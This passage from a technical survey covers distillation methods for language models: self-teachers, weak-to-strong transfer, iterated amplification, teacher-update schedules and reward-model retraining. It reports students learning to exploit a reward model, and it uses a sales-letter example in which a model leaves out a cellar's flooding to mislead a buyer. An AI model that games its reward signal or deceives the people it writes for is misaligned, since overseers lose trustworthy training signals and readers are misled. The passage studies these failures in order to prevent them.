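When a teacher fails a problem, many of its scores on the student's attempt could still be sound. Rather than discard these attempts, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, give them different weights. They store the student's responses and the teacher's scores once, then train a copy of the student only on problems that the teacher solved. An attempt at a problem the teacher failed gets more weight if this training made the copy consistently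 more likely to produce it.

This raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 66.4% to 69.1% on one competition and from 40.5% to 42.1% on another. It took about 22 GPU hours, compared with 36 to 48 for methods that collect new responses throughout, and needed no recovery tests. The weight measures only how closely an attempt resembles what the student learned from problems the teacher could solve, not whether the attempt is right.

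No program or answer key can check whether the outcome of the cellar letter was good, but the developers can still use the recovery test. They give the teacher the student's opening, "Now that the cellar is waterproof", have it finish the letter several times, and ask people or an unrelated grader whether the buyer would learn about the flooding from each finished letter. If most of the letters leave the flooding out, the developers should exclude the teacher's scores after that opening from the training, and the opening itself needs a correction.

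## Teaching a student as capable as its teacher

A student that has caught up with its teacher gains little from copying it, and may lose skills that the teacher lacks. The teacher can still help if it has information the student doesn't have, or more time to work on a problem. Even a weaker model can help if training has recently improved it, because the student can learn from the change. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, which is seldom possible for conduct.

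### A copy of the student with extra information

Privileged information is anything the teacher can read during training that the student can't, such as a worked solution. A model that fails a problem may still be able to follow the solution and see where an attempt goes wrong. Developers can therefore turn a copy of the student into its teacher, called a self-teacher, by putting the solution in the copy's prompt.

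*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a form of on-policy distillation in which a self-teacher is given worked solutions to mathematics problems. The student attempts each problem without help. The self-teacher then scores every token of the attempt, using a prompt that contains the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.

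OPSD raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average score on four competition tests from 50.0% to 52.2%, compared with 51.3% for GRPO. OPSD needed one response of about 1,000 tokens per problem, while GRPO needed eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, OPSD reached 30.0% and GRPO 30.5%, perhaps because the smaller model could make less use of the solutions. Each reported score is the best from many checkpoints, so differences of a point mean little.

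Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) gives the self-teacher an example of a good response instead. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on choosing the right software tool for a request. It was right 42% of the time without an example and 100% with a relevant one in its prompt. Training then taught the student to do better without the example. A model taught three skills in turn with SDFT kept the earlier ones, whereas a model trained with SFT on the same examples lost them.

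SDFT can also teach facts. In one test, a model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training data ended. After SDFT, it answered 89% of questions correctly in every detail and 98% of indirect questions correctly, compared with 80% on both measures after SFT. SDFT took about four times as long as SFT, and a 3-billion-parameter student did worse with it than with SFT. Students also sometimes began answers with "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training mostly stopped this.

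*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the feedback a program returns when it checks the student's work, such as a failed test or an error message.

### One failed answer, scored twice

Suppose the student has to write a function that averages a list of numbers, and it writes a single line, `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`. The test program runs the function on an empty list and reports "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero".

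Without this message, the self-teacher is the same model as the student with the same prompt, so it gives every token the same probability and every score is zero. The table uses invented probabilities to show what might happen at the first token of the line once the message is in the self-teacher's prompt.

| First token | Student | Self-teacher with the error message | Score before the message | Score after it |
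|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.50 |
| if | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0 | +2.24 |

The program crashed at the division, but "return" gets the low score because the code should have checked for an empty list first. An ordinary failing grade would have lowered the score of every token in the answer by the same amount.

On 131 recent programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter student from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores into one score per response, SDPO still beat GRPO, so some of the benefit came from the error messages and some from the token-by-token scoring.

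When the only feedback is pass or fail, SDPO shows the self-teacher one of the student's own successful attempts at the same problem. SDPO can also learn before the student has had any success, which RL on pass-or-fail grades cannot do. On problems that the student almost never solved in 64 tries, continued training on the error messages found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. The advantage shrank in smaller models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

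### When more information teaches less

Giving a self-teacher more information usually helps it solve more problems, but may not help its student. Hübotter and colleagues tried adding the student's failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt, alongside the error message and a correct solution. The student's final score fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. The self-teacher tended to repeat the failed attempt when it could see it.

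In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), Tian, Liu and colleagues replaced the full solution with short hints. The table gives the average of each student's best scores on three mathematics competitions.

| What the self-teacher saw | Tokens | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
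| Name of a strategy | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| A way of framing the problem | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category of problem | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

A few words naming the category of problem produced about as much improvement as a full solution. The differences between hints are small, and several rows come from a single run.

One reason is that a self-teacher given the solution doesn't need to explore. It gives low probability to words such as "wait" and to checks that a student without the solution would need. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes experiments in which privileged information lowered the accuracy of models trained for long reasoning by up to 17% in relative terms. It rates information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution. *DOPD* (2026) found that giving only the teacher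 extra information helped slightly at first and then made the student worse. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of information on agent tasks and found that the useful kinds changed the scores most at the student's actual mistakes. How much the information helped the teacher was a poor predictor of how much it helped the student.

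A more radical criticism is that OPSD's students don't learn from the solutions at all. It concerns a safeguard in the method. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues explain that style words had much larger divergences than mathematical ones and dominated the training. They therefore capped how much each token in the vocabulary could add to the forward KL. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, showed that a very low cap reverses the update. A token that exceeds the cap no longer pulls the student towards the teacher, and its new target is

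$$r_i = Q_C\, p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the student's probability and $Q_C$ is the teacher's total probability for all the capped tokens. Every other token gets the same amount plus the teacher's own probability for it. Suppose the student gives "dry", "wet" and "cool" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Only "wet" exceeds the cap, so $Q_C$ is 0.8 and the targets are 0.66, 0.16 and 0.18. The student learns to say "wet" less often, although the teacher strongly favours it.

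Without the cap, a 1.7-billion-parameter student moved towards its self-teacher and wrote shorter answers, and its score on one competition fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. Students trained with the cap moved away from their self-teachers, wrote longer answers and improved. He and colleagues then trained students to move away deliberately. This raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from about 26% to 73.3%, or to 71.5% when the self-teacher's solutions were for different problems.

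These students began with long reasoning switched off. Zhao and colleagues report 75.2% for the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same competition before any training, apparently with long reasoning on. Moving away from the self-teacher may therefore have done little more than switch long reasoning back on. The results come from one competition and one training seed, but they give good reason to doubt that OPSD's gains come from the solutions. They also complicate the comparison of hints, because Tian and colleagues also used a capped loss.

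The criticism does not easily apply to the other two methods. Longer reasoning can't give a model facts about a disaster missing from its training data, and SDPO's students became more accurate while writing much shorter answers.

### Extra information about conduct

None of these studies measured honesty or harmfulness. The closest evidence is a test for side effects, in which the SDPO student's creative writing score, as judged by a model, fell from 13.7 to 11.1 after training on code, and the GRPO student's fell to 10.8.

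The basic idea has worked for conduct, though. Most of the effect of Anthropic's advice dialogues came from answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten with access to the constitution. That training was SFT on finished text, and it is an open question whether token scores from a self-teacher that has read the constitution would work as well.

The choice of information matters more here because no test will catch the student learning the wrong thing. If the self-teacher is given a survey that says the cellar floods every April, it will give a high score to a letter that mentions April, and a student without the survey may learn to invent dates. A section of the written standard is safer, because it applies to many requests and the student can learn to follow it without seeing it. An example response can also work, as in SDFT, if all its facts are in the request. Developers can test the choice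 by having the self-teacher score an honest letter and a misleading one, with and without the information. The information is useful only if it widens the gap between the two scores.

### Copies with more time

A model that answers immediately may do worse than the same model working for an hour with several copies of itself. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using this difference repeatedly, in a scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person or a model breaks a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current student answer them, and combines the results into a better answer than one copy could give. In the distillation step, a new student learns to give that answer directly. Copies of the new student then work together on harder questions.

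For the cellar letter, one copy could list what the seller knows about the flooding, a second could read only the letter and state what a buyer would expect next April, and a third could compare the two. The next student would learn to leave the misleading sentence out of its first draft.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its network chose better moves when it had time to search ahead, and it was trained to predict those moves without searching. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested iterated amplification on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The learner learned to solve hard cases without seeing their correct answers, but a program supplied the right way to break each problem down, and nobody has such a program for questions of conduct.

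The main objection is that errors may build up over the rounds. Suppose an answer is right only if ten smaller answers are all right, and each of those is right 98% of the time. The answer is then right about 82% of the time. If the next round builds a harder answer out of ten answers like that one, the harder answer is right only about 13% of the time. Having three copies of the model vote on every answer would keep both figures above 98%, but only if the copies made mistakes independently. Copies of one model are unlikely to do so, since even different models often made the same errors when they graded responses.

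Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected that small flaws in the copies could grow when many copies work together. Christiano hoped the amplified group would be capable enough to detect flaws in the student it was training. In Go, the result of each game provided a check independent of the network's own judgement. In mathematics and code, an answer key or a test can do the same. For conduct, people have to check a sample in every round. If every copy treats "honest" as excluding only false statements, the copies will still approve "dry all summer" after a longer discussion.

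### A stronger student with a weaker supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and collaborators at OpenAI studied what happens when the teacher is clearly weaker than the student. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people.

They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A large model then trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best score it could be expected to reach. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

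$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly that share on language tasks when it learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2. Burns and collaborators favoured the explanation that the large model already had the relevant knowledge, and the faulty labels were enough for it to learn which task to do. Adding a loss term that strengthened the student's own confident predictions helped it ignore some of the supervisor's mistakes.

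The result was much weaker on the task closest to conduct, predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. There the student recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The measure also needs correct labels, which the developers don't have for many questions of conduct.

Later work helps explain when a student can surpass its supervisor. In 2024 Moses Charikar and collaborators proved, for a simplified setting, that the student's gain is at least as large as its remaining disagreement with the supervisor's labels. A student that copies every label gains nothing, so on-policy distillation, which trains the student to match its teacher at every token, is a poor way to learn from a weaker model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a student that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition fell to about 50% after on-policy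 distillation from a teacher that scored 51.3%.

### Copying the change in a weaker model

That teacher had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% through RL. Feng and colleagues had the student learn from this improvement instead of from the teacher's final behaviour. Their method, Direct-OPD, compares the small model's probabilities before and after RL and applies the ratio to the larger student:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_S(a)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a)}{\pi_-(a)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

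Here $\pi_S$ is the student before this training, $\pi_-$ and $\pi_+$ are the small model before and after RL, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. The table uses invented probabilities and a $\lambda$ of 1.

| Next token | Small model before RL | Small model after RL | Larger student | Target when copying the model | Target when copying the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
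| wet | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| cool | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The larger student already prefers "wet" more strongly than the small model does, so copying the small model would weaken that preference. Copying the change strengthens it.

With this method, the student that had fallen to about 50% rose to 63.1%. The transfer took about four hours on eight processors. RL on the small model took about 160 hours on 32 processors, half as long as RL on the large one.

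Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, add the same kind of difference to the logits of the student's starting model. Their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 48.8% for its 4-billion-parameter teacher and 46.5% for a student that copied that teacher. On code, it did better than the copying student but slightly worse than the teacher. The researchers then tried the difference between two untrained models of different sizes, which raised the student's mathematics average from 17.0% to 23.0%.

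Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, had less success with pairs of models that differed in size. One such pair added 3.4 points and another took away 1.0, while RL on a 4-billion-parameter model added 26.8. The performance gap within each pair may explain why the two studies' results differ. Yu and colleagues' pair differed by 13 points in mathematics, while the pairs that did little for Wu and colleagues differed by 9 points or less. Across all of Wu and colleagues' pairs, a larger gap generally meant a larger gain for the student.

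Whether a change transfers also depends on the model family. Changes in Qwen3 models helped other Qwen3 models but did almost nothing for the older Qwen2.5 models, or made them worse. When a Qwen2.5 model was used as the "before" model, the Qwen2.5 students gained 2 to 7 points. A short trial is the only reliable way to find out whether a change will transfer.

Ratios can also mislead when both probabilities are tiny. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a token whose probability is one in a million in one model and one in a billion in the other. The ratio is 1,000, although neither model is likely to write the token. The study limits the method to tokens that the teacher supports. Feng and colleagues got better results from training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response than on the first 6,000, possibly because the small models'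 ratios became unreliable late in the student's text.

All of these tests used mathematics and code, apart from small checks on science questions and instruction following. One advantage of the method for conduct is that faults the small model had both before and after its training largely cancel out, so a longstanding habit of flattery should not pass to the student. The student does pick up faults that the training introduced. Feng and colleagues show that, under the usual assumptions, the ratio recovers the reward that the small model trained on. If the grader that supplied this reward gave higher scores to answers with headings, the larger student will learn to favour headings too.

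Developers can quickly use an answer key to check whether a change in the small model's mathematics was worth copying. To check a change in its conduct, they can have the model write the same few hundred letters before and after its RL, and ask people to compare each pair without knowing which letter is which. If the later letters disclose the flooding more often but also lecture the seller, the team should fix the small model's training before transferring anything to the large one.

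## When and how to update the teacher

A fixed teacher helps less as its student improves, because the student makes fewer mistakes and the teacher is more likely to "correct" an answer that was already right. Updating the teacher can make it useful again, but a teacher that follows its student may also copy the student's faults. Developers first need to check whether the teacher has stopped helping.

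### When corrections do more harm than good

Suppose the teacher is right in 90% of cases and the student in 60%, their errors are independent, and training moves the student to the teacher's answer whenever they differ. Training then replaces a wrong answer with a right one in 36% of cases (0.4 × 0.9) and a right answer with a wrong one in 6% (0.6 × 0.1), so helpful changes outnumber harmful ones by 6 to 1.

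| Student's accuracy | Helpful corrections | Harmful corrections | Helpful per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 92% | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.78 |

Helpful and harmful corrections are equally common when the student becomes as accurate as the teacher. This holds even if the two models' errors aren't independent, because the share of helpful corrections minus the share of harmful ones always equals the teacher's accuracy minus the student's. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, there are fewer corrections of both kinds.

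The teacher's accuracy on the student's current output is the figure that matters. If it is lower than the teacher's accuracy on ordinary text, the teacher starts to do harm earlier than the table indicates. Having tests or people identify the student's wrong answers can delay that harm, because the teacher can then correct only those answers and cannot spoil the right ones.

### A fixed teacher measured over time

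Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, measured this decline in text recognition. They trained a 2-billion-parameter student to transcribe images of pages exactly, including deliberate misspellings such as "wcrsen", which models tend to correct. The teacher was a copy of the student's base model, fine-tuned on 200,000 transcription examples and then frozen. Its prompt contained the correct text but not the image.

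The researchers trained the student with GRPO alone. They then had the teacher score saved versions of the student on the same 1,000 pages, and examined the scores for tokens in misspelled words. They counted a score as helpful if the teacher's probability for a correct token was more than 0.1 higher than the student's, or if its probability for a wrong token was more than 0.1 lower. They counted the reverse as harmful.

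| Training step | Misspelled words copied correctly | Helpful scores | Harmful scores | Helpful per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 3,732 | 297 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 94.2% | 2,270 | 3,443 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 97.8% | 1,261 | 8,908 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 98.1% | 1,175 | 10,273 | 0.11 |

Some of these harmful scores are less serious than they look. In 43% of the harmful scores at step 300, the teacher's most likely token still fitted the correct text. The student had also learned to write misspelled words in smaller pieces, about 3.8 tokens per word instead of 1.2, and the teacher may have assigned such pieces low probability even when they were correct. A stricter count treats a score on a correct token as harmful only if the teacher's most likely token contradicted the page. By that count, helpful scores still outnumber harmful ones by more than 2 to 1 at step 100, but at step 200 harmful scores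 outnumber helpful ones by more than 3 to 1.

The teacher was still reliable on the student's remaining mistakes. At step 300 it gave all 25 wrong tokens a much lower probability. Nearly everything else the student wrote was already right, so most of the teacher's scores could only do harm.

Wang and colleagues therefore kept the teacher and reduced its influence where the student was doing well. The student writes eight transcriptions of each page, and each gets a score between 0 and 1 from a comparison with the correct text. If any of them scores at least 0.95, the method turns distillation off for that page. Otherwise, it multiplies the distillation loss by

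$$f(\bar R) = \frac{e^{-3\bar R} - e^{-3}}{1 - e^{-3}}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score of the eight. The weight is about 18% at an average of 0.5 and less than 2% at 0.9. RL on the transcription scores continues throughout.

On a separate test with 500 pages, the student copied 51.5% of the altered words correctly after RL alone and 55.5% when the teacher had a constant weight. Reducing the weight steadily over the run gave 56.9%, using the teacher only on low-scoring transcriptions gave 57.8%, and the full method gave 59.9%. With a second student, a constant weight did worse than RL alone, scoring 41.7% against 52.6%, while the full method scored 56.4%. These results come from one kind of task, and gaps of a point or two could be noise. But for a team with an answer key, reducing the teacher's weight takes far fewer resources than replacing the teacher.

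### Falling ratings for answers that have not changed

Other signs of a stale teacher are harder to interpret. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote one answer to each prompt and rated it alongside five of the student's answers, on a scale from 0 to 6. Over three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the average rating of GPT-4o's answers fell from 4.86 to 4.42 and then to 4.26. The student's average rose from 3.28 to 4.43, and was above GPT-4o's in the third round.

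GPT-4o's answers did not depend on the student, so the training could not have made them worse. But each round used different prompts, and the later ones may have been harder. GPT-4o also rated the six answers to a prompt together, so its own answer may have looked weaker beside better ones. Tsai and colleagues could not separate these explanations and warn against splitting the change into student improvement and rating drift. They ran the experiments in 2024, with GPT-4o as teacher, grader and final judge. In the final test, the student nearly matched GPT-4o, winning 388 comparisons, losing 416 and tying one.

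The study also shows the harm in assuming that the teacher's answer is always better. In the first round, the selection rule produced 25,093 training pairs in which GPT-4o's answer beat the student's and 2,373 in which it lost. By the third round, the counts were 6,057 and 7,602, although the rule made it easier for the student's answers to win. After adjusting for answer length, a student trained with GPT-4o's answers always marked as better had a win rate of 35.2%, compared with 43.9% for one trained on the ratings. Without the adjustment, the two students did equally well, and each result is from a single run.

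### A checking routine

A team can avoid much of this ambiguity by having the teacher judge the same set of responses in every round, one response at a time. A second set of recent responses shows whether the teacher can still judge what the student writes now.

1. Before training, the developers collect several hundred responses of varied quality to requests that the written standard covers. At least two people label each one and settle their disagreements. This fixed set stays out of all training data and prompts.
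2. In each round, the teacher judges the fixed set again with the instructions it uses in training.
3. The current student answers a second list of held-out requests, which also stays the same from round to round. People label a sample of these answers without seeing the teacher's judgements.
4. The developers count the new answers in which the teacher would correct a real fault and those in which it would spoil something acceptable.
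5. They also record how often the teacher gives all of the student's answers to a request the same score.

| Teacher on the fixed set | Teacher on new answers | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people as before | Agrees, and still separates good answers from bad | None | Leave the teacher alone |
| Agrees as before | Agrees, but gives almost every answer the same score | Nothing left to distinguish | Harder requests or a more detailed rubric |
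| Agrees as before | Agrees less often | The student's new text is beyond the teacher or misleads it | Use the teacher only on known failures, or update it |
| Agrees less often | Any result | Teacher drift, or a change in the prompt or software | Restore the previous teacher |

The last row can apply even if the developers have never updated the teacher, because a provider may change a hosted model. A small edit to the grading instructions can have the same effect.

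A team needs enough labeled corrections to show whether the teacher does more good than harm. For example, 20 helpful corrections and 15 harmful ones are too few. A team with such a result needs more labels before it spends weeks building a new teacher.

### What to change

The teacher's prompt is the quickest thing to change and the easiest to restore. When every letter about the cellar discloses the flooding, the developers can add a criterion about whether the letter states how often the cellar floods. They can also add recent letters with people's judgements as worked examples, or give the teacher a searchable memory of such cases. The entries in that memory should come from people, because if the teacher stores its own judgements and consults them later, one early mistake can influence hundreds of grades.

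Changing the teacher's weights takes more work but can improve its judgement on text that a prompt can't help with. Wang and colleagues gave the correct text to both their fine-tuned teacher and the base model. The fine-tuned teacher gave a clearly lower probability to 69.6% of the student's wrong tokens, while the base model did so for only 20.5%. Students trained with the fine-tuned teacher copied 59.9% of the altered words correctly, compared with 54.4% for those trained with the base model.

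Developers can also adapt the teacher to the student's prefixes. They take prefixes from the student's recent answers, including some that contain mistakes, and have the teacher complete each one several times. They then fine-tune the teacher on the continuations that pass an outside check, but not on the prefixes themselves. Cho and colleagues' recovery test already produces this kind of data. The method resembles DAgger, except that it trains the teacher, rather than the student, on situations the student creates. Wang and colleagues trained their teacher on correct transcriptions, so their result supports training a teacher for the task but does not test adapting it to the student's prefixes.

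Replacing the whole model makes sense when the teacher lacks an ability that the student now needs. The developers should then compare candidates as they did at the start, because the new model may have its own style and hidden traits. Its scores will not be comparable with the old teacher's, so a rise in the average grade from 6 to 7 on the day of the change does not necessarily mean that the student has improved.

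### Retraining a grader on new responses

If the grader is a reward model, it learned from responses that an earlier version of the student wrote, and RL then leads the student to write responses unlike any in that training data. The developers can collect new judgements on the student's latest responses and train the reward model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how best to repeat this process over four rounds.

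The student had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people and served as the true measure of quality. In each round, the student wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the large model chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new small reward model on these choices, then trained the student against it.

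After one round, long training pushed the student's true score below zero once it had moved about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. After four rounds, students that restarted from the original model each round still had a positive true score at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The reward model's scores never fully matched the true scores.

Training each new reward model on all the pairs collected so far worked best. By the fourth round, this meant four times as many pairs as using only the latest ones. A mix of old and new pairs the size of one round was only slightly better than the latest pairs alone, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the mix of ages. Averaging the old and new reward models was no better than using the latest one, but combining their scores worked almost as well as pooling the data when the reward models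 had 160 million parameters.

Wolf and colleagues also compared starting weights for the student in each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Students that continued from the previous round had often already learned to exploit the reward model, and a better reward model did not correct this. Their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting partway between the original weights and the previous round's gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

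The models were tiny by current standards, and a reward model grades more consistently than a group of people. Restarting also discards whatever the student learned in earlier rounds. Relearning it would take a lot of compute for a large model, so the result supports keeping good checkpoints more than it supports always restarting.

### Four schedules for a self-teacher

Because a self-teacher is a copy of the student, the developers have to decide how its weights should follow the student's. They can freeze the copy at the start, replace it at every step, replace it at longer intervals, or use an EMA teacher, whose weights follow an exponential moving average:

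$$\phi_t = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the student's weights at step $t$, $\phi_t$ is the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the teacher follows the student. With an $\alpha$ of 0.04, the teacher moves 4% of the way towards the student at each step. If the student suddenly went wrong and stayed wrong, the teacher's weights would be halfway to the student's after 17 steps.

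Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, describe the problem with a teacher that moves. Let $D(T\,\|\,S)$ be the forward KL divergence between teacher and student. Its change from step $k$ to the next splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{D(T_k\|S_{k+1}) - D(T_k\|S_k)}_{\text{student improvement}} \; + \; \underbrace{D(T_{k+1}\|S_{k+1}) - D(T_k\|S_{k+1})}_{\text{teacher drift}}$$

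The student's update lowers the first part if the step is small enough, but nothing controls the sign of the second. Freezing the teacher makes the second part zero, but the student then has less to learn as it approaches the teacher. Replacing the teacher at intervals alternates between the two conditions. Yang and colleagues argue that no schedule gives the student both a stable target and a lasting source of improvement.

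Here "teacher drift" covers any change in the teacher, so its sign doesn't reliably show whether the teacher has got better or worse. Suppose the only possible words for the cellar are "dry" and "wet". The student gives "wet" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, so the divergence is 0.83 nats. An update raises the student's probability to 0.4, and the divergence falls to 0.33. If the teacher then becomes more honest and gives "wet" 0.9, the divergence rises to 0.55. If the teacher instead becomes more evasive and gives "wet" 0.6, the divergence falls to 0.08, which looks like an improvement in the training log even though the change is worse for the buyer.

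The decomposition therefore helps developers see whether the student or the teacher caused a change in agreement between the two models. Developers can tell whether the teacher improved only by checking it against the fixed human-labelled set.

### Experiments that disagree

Shenfeld and colleagues use an EMA teacher by default for SDFT, which they tested on tool use, science and medical questions. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead froze the teacher at the student's starting weights, because this worked better in mathematics than updating the teacher during training.

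A feedback loop of growing confidence may explain the result in mathematics. On a set of hard problems, Kim and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about 183 times per response without help, but only about 9 times with a full solution in its prompt. A student that learns from this self-teacher becomes more confident. If the developers then copy the student's weights into the teacher, the next self-teacher starts out more confident.

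Freezing the teacher interrupts the loop but doesn't remove its cause. With a frozen teacher that saw full solutions, the same model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition still fell by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the solutions left out the model's private reasoning. The information the teacher is given may therefore matter more here than when the teacher is updated.

*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared all four schedules on multiple-choice chemistry questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had only been pretrained. The self-teacher saw one of the student's successful answers, if there were any.

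| Teacher | Accuracy after 100 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced at every step | Run stopped early | – |
| Replaced every 2 steps | 22.5% | – |
| Replaced every 3 to 20 steps | 59.6% to 67.3% | – |
| Replaced every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| EMA, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 64.5% | – |
| EMA, $\alpha$ = 0.04 | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Frozen at the start | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Replaced only after the student improves | – | 80.6% |

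When the teacher was updated at every step, the responses got longer so quickly that the researchers stopped the run. Guo and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs long periods in which it doesn't change. They compare an EMA teacher with an $\alpha$ of 0.04 to one replaced every 50 steps. Both are roughly 24 steps old on average, but the second did better at first. The other rows fit this explanation less well. Accuracy did not rise steadily as the interval increased from 3 to 20 steps, and the teacher that never changed did worse than the one replaced every 50 steps. The test had only 210 questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

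The collapse in longer training is more convincing. When the teacher was replaced every 50 steps, the student's accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero by step 189. The researchers trace this to step 150, when the schedule replaced the teacher with a copy of the student, whose predictions were unusually spread out at the time. Later replacements copied a student that was already broken. A run that kept the step-100 teacher until the end reached 76.5% accuracy, which supports their explanation. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds on both chemistry and biology, and the student on the 50-step schedule collapsed every time.

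Their remedy replaces the teacher only when three conditions hold: enough steps have passed since the last replacement, the student's recent average reward is clearly higher than it was then, and the longest recent responses are not too long compared with the average. In chemistry, the teacher was replaced at steps 45, 85 and 130. It then stayed the same for 170 steps while the student improved from 75.2% to 80.6%. Without the reward condition, the run collapsed at step 218.

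Their results on all four tasks modify this conclusion somewhat. Each cell below gives the best accuracy during the run, then the accuracy at the end.

| Task | Every 50 steps | EMA, $\alpha$ = 0.04 | After the student improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.4%, 0% | 79.8%, 71.3% | 80.9%, 80.6% |
| Biology | 56.0%, 0% | 56.9%, 47.1% | 57.3%, 48.5% |
| Physics | 70.2%, 67.0% | 72.8%, 66.0% | 73.5%, 70.3% |
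| Tool use | 61.2%, 46.7% | 64.1%, 48.1% | 64.3%, 53.6% |

The best accuracies of the EMA teacher and the conditional schedule differ by about a point at most. The conditional schedule's advantage is mainly that it loses less afterwards, and even so it lost 9 to 11 points in biology and tool use. A team that tests regularly and keeps its best checkpoint might therefore get most of the benefit from a plain EMA teacher. (The researchers found the best figures on the test questions themselves, which flatters every method a little.)

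Differences between the studies may explain their conflicting advice. Kim and colleagues mostly trained models that already reasoned well, so updating the teacher could improve it only a little and could spoil useful habits. Guo and colleagues began with a model that had only been pretrained, so the student soon became much more capable than a teacher frozen at the start. The test tasks also differed. Mathematics tests often need methods that the training problems did not cover, so a student benefits from reconsidering its first idea. Tool use and multiple-choice chemistry are narrower, so a more direct style may do no harm.

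The best schedule also depends on the length of the run. The 50-step schedule was the best at step 100 and the worst at step 300, so a team should test its schedule for as long as it plans to train. If it can't, it is safer to start with a frozen teacher and replace it only when held-out results show that the student has improved and the routine check finds little left to correct. None of these experiments concerned conduct, and nobody has shown which schedule is best for it.

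### Preventing joint drift

When the teacher follows the student, both can move away from the written standard while agreeing with each other more and more. If each new teacher agrees with the one before it on 98% of letters, every update looks harmless, but after ten updates the latest teacher could disagree with the first on up to 20% of letters. Developers should compare each new teacher with people's labels on the fixed set, not only with its predecessor.

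Reusing old training data can also help keep the student stable. Tsai and colleagues mixed some preference pairs from earlier rounds into each new one, up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before. Without the older pairs, the student's length-adjusted win rate was about 10 points lower than in a matched run that included them. The older pairs may have kept the student from returning to faults it had already learned to avoid, although the researchers did not check for specific faults.

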